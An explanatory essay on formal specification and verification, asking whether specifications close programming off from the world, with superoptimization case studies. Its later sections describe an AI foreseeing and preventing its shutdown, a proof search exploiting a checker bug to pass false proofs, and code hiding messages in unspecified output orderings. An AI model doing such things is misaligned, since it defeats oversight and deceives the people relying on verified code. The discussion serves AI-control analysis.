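# Formal specification and whether it makes programming a closed domain

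## Specifications, programs and proofs

A formal specification is a statement, in a logical language, of what a program must do. A program written to satisfy it is called an implementation, and formal verification means proving mathematically that the implementation satisfies the specification. A small program called a proof checker can then go through the proof step by step and accept or reject it. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to three papers: Alan Turing's *Checking a Large Routine* (1949), Robert Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). For a long time, formal verification worked only on small programs, but by the end of the 2000s researchers had verified an operating-system kernel, seL4, and a C compiler, CompCert.

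People disagree about whether good enough specifications would make programming a closed domain, a task in which a formal system fixes the moves, the rules and the test of success. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a specification looks like and what a proof about a program consists of.

A program can be correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, a written description of what it should compute. The 2018 essay *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* gives the example of a program in which 1 × 1 = 2. This is not an error in any absolute sense, because the program's owner may want that result.

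### Preconditions and postconditions

Most textbooks write specifications of small programs as Hoare triples, of the form {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of program. P, the precondition, is a condition on the values of the variables before C runs, and Q, the postcondition, is a condition on their values afterwards. The triple means that if P holds when C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds at the end. (Hoare himself wrote P{Q}R, with Q as the program, which confuses everyone who goes back to the original paper.)

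Hoare gave rules for deriving triples from the program text. The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition. If x > 5 is to hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 > 5 must hold before it. For two commands in a row, the postcondition of the first must serve as the precondition of the second. A loop needs an invariant, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves. If the invariant holds when the loop starts, it still holds when the loop stops, however many passes there were.

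Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 7 and y = 2, the pair (r, q) runs through (7, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3). The invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start because x = x + y × 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so the sum stays the same. When the loop stops, y ≤ r is false, which gives the postcondition that x = r + y × q and r < y. This is what division with remainder means. Hoare's formal proof has twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

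The precondition in this example is "true", so the program may start from any nonnegative x and y. If y = 0, the loop runs forever, because subtracting 0 never reduces r. The triple still holds, since it concerns only runs that finish. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program terminates.

### A specification for sorting

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, so that the input [3,1,2] gives [1,2,3]. The precondition is again "true", because any list will do. An obvious postcondition is that no element of the output is larger than one that comes after it. The list [1,2,3] meets this condition, but so do [5,6], [1,1,1] and the empty list, which has no two elements that could be out of order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list therefore satisfies the specification.

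The specification needs a second clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement (a permutation) of the input. This clause alone is also too weak, since [3,1,2] is a rearrangement of itself. Together, the two clauses allow only the output [1,2,3] for this input.

A specification of sorting requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, and this clause is easy to get slightly wrong. A proper definition requires each value to occur the same number of times in both lists. The quicksort case study in the tutorial for F*, a programming language with a built-in logic, requires only that every element of the input occurs in the output and vice versa. It points out that this condition is "a bit weak" when elements repeat, since it permits the output [2,7] for the input [7,7,2]. Requiring the lists to have the same length is not enough either. In an exercise from UT Austin's *Specifications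 for a Sorting Program*, the input is 7, 7, 2, 3, 6 and the output is 2, 3, 5, 6, 7. The output is in order and has five elements, but it is missing a 7 and contains a 5 that was not in the input.

The finished specification does not mention a method, so a program that tries every rearrangement until it finds an ordered one satisfies it as well as a fast algorithm does. It may also allow more than one result. UT Austin's version sorts phone book entries by name but puts no condition on two entries with the same name, so the programmer may choose either order.

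### Refinement

Pre- and postconditions suit a program that takes an input, returns a result and stops. A file system keeps running, and its users care about what it does while running. The specification of such a program usually describes an abstract machine, with a state and the steps that may change it. In Butler Lampson's example from *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), a file is specified as a sequence of bytes that users can read, write and lengthen. The specification omits the data blocks, index blocks, buffers and crash recovery found in the real code.

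In Lampson's terms, code refines a specification if the behaviours a user can see from the code are a subset of those the specification allows. The subset may be much smaller. For example, a phone-book program that always keeps entries with the same name in their original order refines a specification that permits any order. Because a subset of a subset is a subset, engineers can go from specification to code in several stages and prove each stage separately. For an ordinary sequential program, every Hoare triple that holds of the abstract description also holds of the code, so people can reason about the simple description instead of the complicated program.

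*Lecture 5 notes—Refinement* (Lampson, 2020) shows how such a proof works with a small example. The specification is a memory in which each address holds a value, a write changes the value at one address, and a read returns it. The code has a large main memory and a small, fast cache. It writes only to the cache and copies a value back to main memory when it needs space in the cache, so the two often hold different values for the same address. Main memory may hold 5 while the cache holds 8.

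To connect code and specification, the prover defines an abstraction function, which computes the abstract memory from the state of the code: at each address, take the cache's value if there is one, and main memory's value otherwise. In the example the abstract memory holds 8. The prover then goes through the steps of the code one at a time:

- A write puts a new value in the cache, so the abstract memory changes at that address and nowhere else, as the specification requires.
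- Copying the 8 back to main memory and clearing the cache entry changes a lot inside the code, but the abstract memory holds 8 before and after. The step matches "nothing happens" in the specification.
- A read may first load a value into the cache, which again leaves the abstract memory alone, and then returns the value that the abstract memory holds.

If the code starts in a state that matches the specification, and every step preserves the match, then a user will never see anything the specification rules out, however long the program runs. The prover can therefore cover infinitely many runs by checking a few kinds of step.

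The subset definition has the same weakness as the triple for division. A program that does nothing refines any specification that only forbids behavior, because it does nothing forbidden. Lampson therefore distinguishes safety, what the code may do, from liveness, what it must eventually do. He notes that in practice people mostly want the result within two seconds, which is a safety condition because it is violated once two seconds pass without a result.

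### Semantics

Both kinds of proof need a semantics, which is a mathematical description of what the programs in a given language do, or what the instructions of a given processor do. Lamport argues in *A Formal Basis for the Specification of Concurrent Systems* that a program has no formal specification without a formal statement of what it means to satisfy that specification, and that this requires assigning a mathematical object to every program.

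Hoare showed that a program's proof can depend on how the machine does arithmetic. Computers store integers of limited size. On a toy machine whose only integers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the sum 3 + 1 could be handled in three ways. The operation could have no result, so that the program never completes it, or the answer could stay at 3, or it could wrap round to 0. The statement "x + 1 is greater than x" is true in school arithmetic but fails on the second and third designs, so a proof that relies on it applies only to machines that behave accordingly. Hoare's remedy was to state the assumption as an axiom, so that anyone who moves the program to another machine can see what the proof assumes. CompCert relies on descriptions of this kind for C and for each processor it supports.

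### Proof assistants, automatic verifiers and trust

One of the two common ways to produce the proofs is to use a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. The user writes definitions and theorems in the assistant's language. For instance, a Princeton course text defines a sorting algorithm in Rocq as a function that, for every list of numbers, returns a sorted permutation of that list. To prove that a particular program fits the definition, the user issues commands called tactics, each of which carries out part of the reasoning, such as splitting the proof into cases or starting an induction. A small core program, the kernel, checks the result. In Lean, every tactic must produce a piece of proof in the core logic for the kernel to check, so a faulty tactic can waste the user's time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

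The second way is an automatic verifier. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in, and Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust. The programmer writes the conditions beside the code, with the keyword "requires" for preconditions and "ensures" for postconditions. In the University of Maryland's course text on sorting, for example, the Dafny function that joins two lists has the postcondition that the length of the result is the sum of the two lengths. The verifier works out which logical formulas must be true for the code to meet its conditions, and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for proofs automatically. If the solver can't find a proof, the programmer can help by adding a loop invariant or an intermediate claim. This usually takes less labour than a proof assistant, but it relies on more code, since the translation into formulas and the solver both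 have to be correct.

A proof can take months of ingenuity to find, but checking it is mechanical and doesn't depend on who found it. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built a security mechanism on this fact. An operating-system kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code inside the kernel supplies the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof, without needing cryptography or a trusted third party. If an attacker tampers with the code, the kernel rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered code, in which case that code also obeys the policy.

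All this requires the checker to be sound, meaning that it accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions. Checkers are programs too, so they can have bugs. The recipient must also know which theorem the proof establishes. Lean's developers advise people who receive proofs from a possibly malicious source to write the theorem statement themselves and have a separate tool confirm that the proof is of that statement.

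The trusted computing base is everything that has not been proved correct but must be correct for a proof to hold of the running system. It includes the proof checker, which is often not the largest part. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel and colleagues, describes a system like Necula and Lee's with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines. The checker takes up about 800 of them, the description of one processor's instructions (the Sparc's) nearly 1,500, and the definition of "safe" about 100. The hardware must also be trusted. Hoare conceded in 1969 that even if the program, the compiler and the circuit design were all proved correct, confidence would be limited by the reliability of the electronics.

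### Testing and validation

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by running it on examples. Testing a sorting program on [3,1,2] shows only whether it sorts that list correctly. A proof covers all 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit numbers, which are far too many to test, and every longer list as well. Lampson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence." But a test runs the real program on a real machine, so it can expose a fault in something the proof assumed. Donald Knuth once warned a reader to beware of bugs in code he had "only proved correct, not tried". Model checking falls between testing and proof. A tool systematically explores many of the states that a program can reach. This gives a guarantee only if the tool reaches them all, but Lampson reports that many people find it catches most of the bugs with much less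 work than a proof.

Verification, as in the proofs above, checks an implementation against its specification. Validation checks whether the specification is what people want. In *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, Armstrong (2011) gives the usual pair of questions: did you test what you were supposed to test, and did you test the right things? The sorting program that always returns the empty list can be correctly proved to meet the one-clause specification, but it is useless to someone who wants a sorted phone book. The developers of seL4 caution that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

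Validation cannot rest entirely on proof. One can prove that a detailed specification refines a shorter, more abstract one, but then the shorter one needs validating, and Lampson asks what standard anyone would judge the last specification against. People can partially check a specification by proving that it has consequences they expect, such as a limit on the program's memory use. Some specifications are also executable, so future users can try them out before anyone writes the real code. Beyond these checks, Lampson advises keeping the specification simple, because "a 20 page spec won't be correct."

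## The argument that a specification closes programming off from the world

The specification of sorting mentions only lists, order and rearrangement. Someone who had never seen a phone book could write a program that satisfies it. Some people generalize from this and argue that if a specification can replace everything a programmer would otherwise have to know about users and machines, an AI might become an excellent programmer while knowing nothing about either.

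On this view, a formal specification turns programming into a closed domain, which is a task that meets three conditions:

- Formal rules fix the moves, so it is always clear which steps are legal.
- The same formal system decides what counts as success, and nobody has to look elsewhere for the verdict.
- Finding a good answer and scoring it require no facts from outside the system.

A task can have formal moves and formal scoring and still depend on outside facts. In a multiple-choice history exam, the candidate may choose A, B, C or D, and a machine compares the choices with a key. But the candidate can't work out from the rules when the Thirty Years' War ended.

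### Chess, theorem proving and ordinary programming

Chess meets all three conditions. The rules list the legal moves and define checkmate. A program can look for a good move by assuming that the opponent will always find the best reply, so it can play well without any information about the opponent. It might win sooner if it had evidence that the opponent was tired or bad at endgames. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

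Theorem proving is also a closed domain once somebody has chosen the axioms and written down the statement to prove. The moves are the steps that the logic permits, and a proof checker decides whether a finished proof is valid. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) compares the search for proofs with AlphaZero's search through possible games. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, but a program that checks whether a string is a valid proof can be short. A checker for Metamath, a proof system with a library of over 23,000 theorems in 2023, takes 300 lines of Python.

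Their reason for thinking such a search could succeed is also internal to the system. Suppose a proof consists of 2n symbols, each 0 or 1. There are 2²ⁿ candidates. If a prover can search for the two halves of the proof separately, there are only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 10, this reduces the number of candidates from 1,048,576 to 2,048.

Choosing which theorem to prove isn't part of the closed task, since no axiom determines which theorems are interesting. Proving a dull theorem does little harm in mathematics, but a program that solves the wrong problem can be expensive.

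Ordinary programming meets only the condition about moves. A programming language has a formal grammar, and the compiler rejects any text that breaks it, but the people who use the program decide whether it is any good. In *Teaching Computing Science*, Denning (1989) introduced a debate in a computing magazine, with a talk by Dijkstra and comments from seven colleagues. One of them, Terry Winograd, noted that computers issue payroll cheques and keep car brakes from locking. A payroll program has to make the legal deductions, which cannot be worked out by reasoning about symbols alone. Winograd also asked what his drawing program should do if he dragged the cursor out of the window while drawing a rectangle. Another contributor, Richard Karp, quoted John Ousterhout, who had spent much of the previous two years on bugs in the Sprite operating system. Those bugs arose because the designers had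 been wrong about how the system should behave.

In 1980 Meir Lehman, who had watched programmers work at IBM, proposed a classification that makes roughly the same distinction. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarizes it. A specification formally defines what an S-type program does. For a P-type program, people can state the problem precisely, but any solution has to approximate the real world. An E-type program mechanizes a human activity and is part of the world where people carry out that activity. According to Godfrey (2013), Lehman saw the value of Dijkstra's approach, in which the programmer starts from a rigorous specification, but thought it impractical for industrial software and believed that the important programs were those embedded in the real world. In these terms, the closed-domain argument is that a specification can turn E-type work into S-type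 work, at least for whoever writes the code.

### Dijkstra's firewall

Dijkstra answered the problem of the drawing program by dividing the work, most fully in *A position paper on Software Reliability*, which he wrote as a research fellow of the Burroughs Corporation, between 1973 and 1984. He argued there that people learn to use a hammer by using it, because hitting a nail slightly harder has a slightly greater effect. They can't learn to use a mathematical theorem this way, since they need to know exactly which conclusion it permits under which conditions. Dijkstra thought a program was more like a theorem, because a small change in the input can change the output completely. The user therefore has to rely on the program's stated properties, which make up its specification.

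He adopted the description of a specification as a "logical firewall" between the user and the implementer, in the older sense of a wall that keeps a fire from spreading through a building. The user can rely on the specified result without knowing how the program achieves it, and the programmer can write any program that meets the specification without knowing who will use it or for what.

Dijkstra's argument applies only if the specification treats the inputs and outputs as bare values, without the meaning they have for the user. A program that sorts the numbers 38.0, 36.6 and 41.2 has to return them in the same order whether they are patients' temperatures or book prices. Mathematics can then settle whether a program meets the specification, but users can justify relying on the program only as far as they understand the environment in which they use it. Dijkstra thought that most environments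 were "miles away from being formally defined".

In his closing reply in the 1989 debate, Dijkstra distinguished the "correctness problem" of how to design an engine that meets the specification from the "pleasantness problem" of whether such an engine is the one people would like to have. He wanted to separate them because the first calls for symbol manipulation and the second for psychology and experimentation.

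So Dijkstra thought that the specification keeps the world in software development, but on the user's side. In the position paper he refused to call either problem more important, though he had no doubt about which one scientists should work on, and he added that a scientist may regard the other as a waste of time. The blogger egdaylight notes that Dijkstra took the step from specification to program more seriously than the step from informal problem to specification, which the computer scientist Peter Naur discussed at length.

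Dijkstra took this argument as far as anyone has on the programmer's side. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the talk that started the debate, he described a program as a formula that the programmer has to derive. In his view, the program and its specification together form a conjecture, and the programmer's job is to prove it. He wanted programmers to do this without thinking about what happens when the program runs. His proposed course for first-year students used a programming language that nobody had implemented on campus, so that students would not be tempted to test their programs.

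### Four premises

Dijkstra was writing about human programmers. If an AI takes the programmer's place, his firewall suggests an argument about what the AI has to know. Few authors state the whole argument, but it needs four premises:

1. A system can compute the score that it is optimizing from the formal model.
2. The specification captures what people want.
3. The semantics matches the real language and the real machine.
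4. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

The conclusion is that a system could write and optimize code without representing anything outside the formal model, such as users, companies or the computer that will run the code.

An extremely slow program shows why this follows. Suppose it generates every possible pair of a program and a proof up to a certain length, discards each pair that the checker rejects, computes the score of every remaining program, and keeps the one with the best score. By premise 4, the result satisfies the specification according to the semantics, and by premises 2 and 3 it does what people want when it runs on a real machine. The slow program needs no information about people or machines because it only has to compare strings and count.

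Searching through every possible program and proof is hopeless in practice. If a program and its proof together take up 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates. A useful system needs good guesses about where to look, and those guesses might depend on knowledge of the world. In the 1989 debate, Karp objected to Dijkstra that mathematicians discover things by trial and error, with the help of pictures, analogies and intuitions about time and space. AlphaZero is some evidence on the other side. Human chess players also talk in pictures and analogies, but AlphaZero learned to judge positions from the rules alone. However, chess has one set of rules while programming has a new specification for every task, so the comparison can't show how well a system without any knowledge of the world would program.

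Premise 1 closes the task, given a fixed specification, semantics and checker. A system working from a bad specification and a wrong description of the processor is still in a closed domain, but it produces programs that nobody wants. The other premises connect the closed task to the job people needed done, and each can fail separately.

Many programs may satisfy the same specification, and people usually want a fast one. A system can calculate a program's score if the score is the number of instructions that the formal model executes, but not if it is how long customers wait for a page to load. The undated essay *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* proposes a compromise, in which programmers write their performance requirements in the language and the compiler reports an error if it can't produce code that is fast enough. This requires a model from which the compiler can predict speed, and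 whether such cost models are good enough is a question about optimization under a fixed specification.

De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) open their critique of program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asked how someone proposing a precise definition of logical correctness, meant to match his vague intuition, intended to show that the two were the same. The question applies equally to a specification of a payroll program. A proof cannot answer it, because one of the two things being compared is not formal.

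The blog post by egdaylight retells an example of Dijkstra's. A machine adds two integers in one microsecond, unless the sum is a prime multiple of 7, in which case the addition takes so long that programmers can't ignore it. A semantics that describes only the results of addition would be correct for this machine, and a proof based on it would be valid. But a programmer who wanted a fast program would have to consider which numbers it would add. Dijkstra blamed the machine and kept the abstraction, though someone who has to run a program on that machine may disagree.

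In most systems, the only part of the checker that has to be correct is a small core program, such as Lean's kernel. But a bug there would be more dangerous with a powerful search than with a human prover. A person who hits a bug by accident will probably notice that the theorem is absurd. A search that aims only at acceptance would count an accepted false proof as a success, and might well find a false proof sooner if it is shorter than any valid one. Finding it would require no information about the world.

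Premises 2 and 3 go back to the beginning of the field. Hoare opened his 1969 paper by calling programming an exact science, because people can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Towards the end he added two conditions, that the user's intentions can be described rigorously and that the implementation of the language conforms to the axioms used in the proof.

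### Proof as a means of control

Tegmark and Omohundro, the best-known advocates of proof in AI safety, want to use it to control AI systems that may be smarter than humans and hostile to them. Their paper doesn't make the closed-domain argument, though it is easily misread that way. They extend Necula and Lee's method, in which code comes with its own proof, because even a very intelligent system can't prove a falsehood. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

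They divide the work into discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that it does. They would leave the specification to humans, with help from AI, and they consider the code and the proof to be the two really hard parts. To the objection that nobody can yet formalize "don't harm humans", they reply that many useful properties are easier to state. Their example is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which they call "quite easy" to specify. (Anyone who has lost a password and phoned a help desk will see that the word "valid" needs some work.)

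They also argue that only proof is enough. Real computers have a finite number of states, and by Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful adversary may find. This is right for a finite machine and a property of its behaviour. One could in principle examine every state the machine can reach, which would either produce a violation or amount to a proof. But the proof might be far too long for anyone to find or check, and the reasoning applies only to the machine in the model, so it does not rule out attacks outside the model, such as heating up the real chip.

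Tegmark and Omohundro propose to prove things about hardware as well as software, and to write formal models of physical and even social systems. In their scheme, a DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety. Dijkstra kept the world out of the specification so that mathematics could deal with what was left, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want to bring much of the world into it. They assume that the AI writing the proofs may have a very good world model.

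Kleppmann (2025) predicted in *Prediction*, a December blog post, that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Companies rarely use it because proofs take so much labour that, for most systems, the bugs cost less. The original proof of seL4 took about half a person-day for each line of code. Kleppmann expected language models to take over this labour within a few years. He thought them unusually well suited to it because a proof checker rejects a hallucinated proof and the model has to try again. He also expected people to eventually stop reading AI-generated code, as they have stopped reading the machine code that a compiler produces.

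This clearly states premise 4 and what it makes possible. Kleppmann does not assume premise 2. He writes that the challenge will move to defining the specification correctly, which is the main reply to the closed-domain argument. He still regards this as progress because specifications are much quicker to write than proofs. He also thinks AI could help by translating between formal and natural language, and considers the risk of mistranslation manageable.

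*Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* comes closest to the full argument. The aim is to state requirements so precisely that any program meeting them will be acceptable. A company can then treat its code as disposable and regenerate all of it whenever its requirements change. The essay's example is a government that gives each software project to two contractors who are bitter competitors. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that satisfies it. The first contractor must therefore write as if the second will read every clause as uncharitably as possible.

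The usual objection is that the real world is too complicated to specify. The essay's answer is that automation will be so profitable that businesses will simplify the parts of the world where they use it, and that these parts will grow and merge. This is an uncertain prediction about the economy, and it implies that premise 2 does not hold for much of the world today.

### Whether a capable programmer needs a world model

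The argument bears on AI risk because, in a common picture of how AI could become dangerous, a system plans using a world model, an internal representation of things outside its formal task. It predicts the outcomes of possible actions and chooses the action whose outcome scores best by its goals. Such a system could foresee that people will switch it off, and act to prevent it. If programming at a high level requires this sort of planning, then anyone who builds an excellent AI programmer also builds an AI that can plan in this way. If a specification closes programming off from the world, it might be possible to build an excellent AI programmer without that ability.

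The four premises support the weak claim that a system does not need a world model to write and optimize code under a specification. They do not support the strong claim that a system which does this well will lack one, because they describe the task, and a system may have abilities that its task does not require.

For example, Dijkstra wanted his first-year students to manipulate formulae without interpreting them, and he even wanted to rename "true" and "false" as "black" and "white" to cut the links to intuition. A student could do all the exercises perfectly this way and still know about the exam, the professor and the weather, and be able to form a plan involving all three.

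The strong claim depends on how the system learned to program. A system that had learned only from formal rules and its own attempts, as AlphaZero did, would have had little opportunity to learn about people. But Kleppmann expects the proofs to come from language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Tegmark and Omohundro list writing code, proving theorems, deceiving people and manipulating them among the abilities of the language models of 2023. A language model keeps what it has learned when it is given a formal specification. It may even learn something about its situation from the specification, if a variable has a name like "patient_temperature".

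An implementer with a world model also makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. The phone book specification, for example, allows five people called Smith to appear in any of 120 orders. A search without a world model will pick one of these orders for speed or arbitrarily. An implementer with a model of its readers and the goal of sending one of them a message could use the order as a code, since 120 possibilities are more than enough to represent a letter of the alphabet. The proof of correctness would be valid in both cases. The specifier could rule this out by requiring the original order, but only after thinking of the possibility.

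## Optimizing code under a fixed specification

The closed-domain argument depends on a system being able to compute its score from the formal model alone. This looks most plausible when the task is to speed up an existing program. The old program can serve as the specification, so nobody has to write one. For every input, the new program must return what the old one returns. It must also reproduce any bugs, but people have at least been using the program with those bugs already. The score is speed, which seems countable.

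### Superoptimization

An ordinary compiler translates a program into machine instructions and improves them using rules chosen in advance, such as replacing a multiplication by 8 with a shift by three binary places. The output is usually good but often not the fastest possible. A superoptimizer searches through machine programs for a faster one that does the same thing.

Suppose the old program multiplies x by 5. The search might propose the single instruction "add 4 to x", which is faster than a multiplication. This correctly gives 5 for x = 1, but it gives 6 instead of 10 for x = 2, so the search discards it. Later it proposes shifting x two bits to the left, which multiplies it by 4, and then adding the original x. This candidate passes every test, so it's worth trying to prove that the two programs agree for all x. If the proof succeeds and the candidate is faster, it replaces the old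 program.

The word "superoptimizer" comes from Massalin, whose 1987 program enumerated all sequences of instructions and used a few test inputs to throw out most of the wrong ones. Each additional instruction multiplies the number of sequences, and *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues) reports that Massalin's program reached 12 instructions after several hours on a 16 MHz computer. Denali (2002) gave a solver conjectures such as "no program can compute P in at most 8 cycles", and refuting one produces a program that does. STOKE (2013) made random changes to a program and scored each version on both correctness and speed, which let it optimize programs tens of instructions long.

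DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023), a descendant of AlphaZero, treated optimization as a game. Each move added one instruction to a sorting program, and the reward depended on whether the program sorted its test inputs and how fast it ran. AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, where the human benchmark took 18, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted the routines, and DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70% on short lists and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 elements. For three numbers, tests can prove a program correct if it only compares and moves its inputs. Such a program treats [2,3,1] exactly like [20,30,10], so the 13 possible orderings, counting ties, cover every case. Within two months, Cassio Neri published the preprint *Shorter and Faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

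### Checking that two programs are equivalent

For larger functions, passing tests is weak evidence of correctness. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud-computing company, said in a talk that it proves its cryptographic code correct because, at 50 million secure requests a second, customers notice a bug even in a rarely used path. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a billion requests occurs every 20 seconds on average.

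CryptOpt is a superoptimizer for the large-integer arithmetic in elliptic-curve cryptography. Its equivalence checker runs each program on symbols instead of numbers, so one check covers every input. If the registers start out holding X, Y and Z, an addition might leave Y + Z in a register, and by the end each output holds a longer expression. Two programs for X·(Y + Z) + Z² + Y may add the terms in different orders, one computing (X·(Y + Z) + Z²) + Y and the other (Z² + Y) + X·(Y + Z). The checker gives each distinct expression an index. Before it looks up a sum, it removes the brackets around nested sums and sorts the terms, so both versions get the same index. If all the outputs of the two programs have matching indices, the programs are equivalent.

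Kuepper and colleagues proved in Rocq that any code the checker accepts is correct, so a bad search, like a faulty tactic in Lean, can only waste time. Checking took between 0.06 seconds and about five minutes per function.

Checking equivalence is this easy because the programs have no loops or branches, and the checker rejects anything that contains a jump. With a loop, someone usually has to find an invariant that connects the states of the two programs, much as Hoare needed one for division. No procedure can decide equivalence for programs in general.

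Even "does the same thing" needs a definition. The old and new programs can't start in identical machine states, because their code differs and is itself stored in memory. They may also finish with different values in scratch space, which is acceptable. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) specify by hand, for each pair of programs, which registers and memory locations must agree before and after. So even when the old program supplies most of the specification, a person still writes a small part of it.

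### How much speed the search finds

CryptOpt takes its input from Fiat Cryptography, a code generator with a correctness proof that all major browsers use for small parts of their secure connections. CryptOpt builds a random correct version of a function and then changes it one step at a time. It may swap an instruction for an equivalent one or move an instruction to another valid position. After each change, it runs the old and new versions on the processor and keeps the faster one. Each run tries 20 starting versions with 1,000 changes apiece, then tries another 180,000 changes on the best of them.

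Across eight Intel and AMD processors, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.42 times as fast as GCC's output and 1.19 times as fast as Clang's. But for Curve448, which needs some of the longer functions, it ran only about as fast as the output of both compilers. CryptOpt also beat the hand-written assembly in a Bitcoin library by 5%, but only in a variant that the checker could not yet verify.

Engineers do more of the work in AWS's *s2n-bignum*, a library of large-integer routines in machine code, each proved correct in the proof assistant HOL Light. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* describes how they sped up RSA signatures on Amazon's Graviton2 processor. Throughput rose from 42 to 81 signatures a second for 4,096-bit keys, and by 33% and 81% for other key sizes. The engineers found faster code partly by using a script to generate and time many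 versions of a code fragment. Longer fragments had too many versions to test, so for those they relied on experience.

Mazzucato and colleagues added equivalence proofs to this library. An engineer proves a plain, slow routine correct, then proves that each optimization step preserves its behaviour, so the correctness proof carries over to the fast routine. They did this for 15 pairs of routines and increased throughput by up to 38% for the basic arithmetic and up to 23% for the elliptic-curve operations that use it. The proofs for those pairs came to 19,000 lines. The whole library had 860,000 lines of proof for 615 routines, or about 1,400 each.

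In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave up proof to cover a wider range of programs. They asked language models to rewrite the assembly that GCC produces at its highest optimization setting for 200 competition programs, which averaged about 130 lines and included loops. They checked the rewrites with about nine tests per program, because existing equivalence checkers could not handle such complicated control flow. Claude Opus 4's rewrites passed all tests for 51.5% of the programs, with an average speed-up of 1.43 (failures count as 1, since the user can keep the compiler's version). In one case it replaced a loop that counts the 1 bits in a number with a single instruction. The researchers then trained a much smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of zero if any test failed and otherwise the measured speed-up. This model passed all tests for 95% of the programs,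 with an average speed-up of 1.46.

In the strongest version of the proposal, language models can write any assembly, and a proof assistant accepts only code that is equivalent to the original. Adam Langley, a cryptographic engineer, tried this in July 2026 and described it in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). He had just written a decompressor in Lean, with language models supplying the proofs, and it ran ten times slower than the standard tool. AWS had published LNSym, a Lean semantics for Arm processors. If optimized Arm code could be proved equivalent to a Lean function, the program could call the fast code at run time, and the models "couldn't introduce any functional bugs".

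Tiny functions worked, and Langley could call the proved assembly from Lean, but neither he nor the several models he used got anything larger to work. Even one of LNSym's own examples, which also counts 1 bits, needed more memory than his computer had. That example uses a tactic that turns a claim about fixed-size numbers into a formula about individual bits and passes it to a solver.

This was one person's side project, and someone with a more specialized checker might get further, but the result fits the others. CryptOpt proves equivalence for functions of several hundred instructions, but only if they never branch. AWS handles loops, but doing so takes a lot of proof engineering. Only the system without proofs was applied to ordinary programs. Generating fast candidates seems to be easier than proving them correct.

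### Where the speed score comes from

A search can score candidate programs with a formal cost model or by timing them. The simplest cost model counts instructions. A better one records how long each instruction takes and which parts of the processor it blocks. On Graviton2, for example, the instruction for the low half of a 64-bit product takes four cycles and stalls the multiplier for two, while the instruction for the high half takes five and stalls the multiplier for three. A tool called SLOTHY uses such timings and a constraint solver to find an instruction order with as few stalls as possible.

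The search stays inside the formal system because no candidate has to run. With SLOTHY and some further changes to the algorithm, Amazon's engineers raised the gain for 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit RSA keys from 80–94% to 95–120%. They could not yet prove the reordered code correct, but Mazzucato and colleagues later supplied that proof. AWS's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that the company has since verified SLOTHY's output for ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. That code ran 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier implementations on Graviton processors, but SLOTHY presumably accounts for only part of the gain because the comparison is between whole implementations.

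Still, the model is simplified, and somebody had to find out how the chip behaves before writing it down. Processor makers don't fully document some features that affect speed, such as the rules for which data to drop from a cache. Kuepper and colleagues therefore designed CryptOpt to treat the processor as an opaque box and measure how fast code runs on it. When a new chip comes out, people can run the search again. Intel's twelfth generation was a major redesign, and CryptOpt had no information about what had changed, but its code ran faster on the new chip than hand-optimized implementations of two elliptic curves, including some that used the chip's more advanced instructions.

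Timing the code was also "surprisingly difficult to get right". Too much timing noise makes the search wander, so CryptOpt runs the two candidates many times in a random, interleaved order and compares the medians. The fastest code for one processor sometimes came from a search on a different one, apparently because timings there were steadier.

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex showed how much a search can exploit real hardware. He wanted a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, and he used a chip whose circuitry can be reconfigured by software. A program started with 50 random configurations of a 100-cell corner of the chip. It loaded each onto the chip, scored the output, and bred new configurations from the better ones. After several thousand generations, the circuit told the tones apart without the clock signal that an engineer would normally use.

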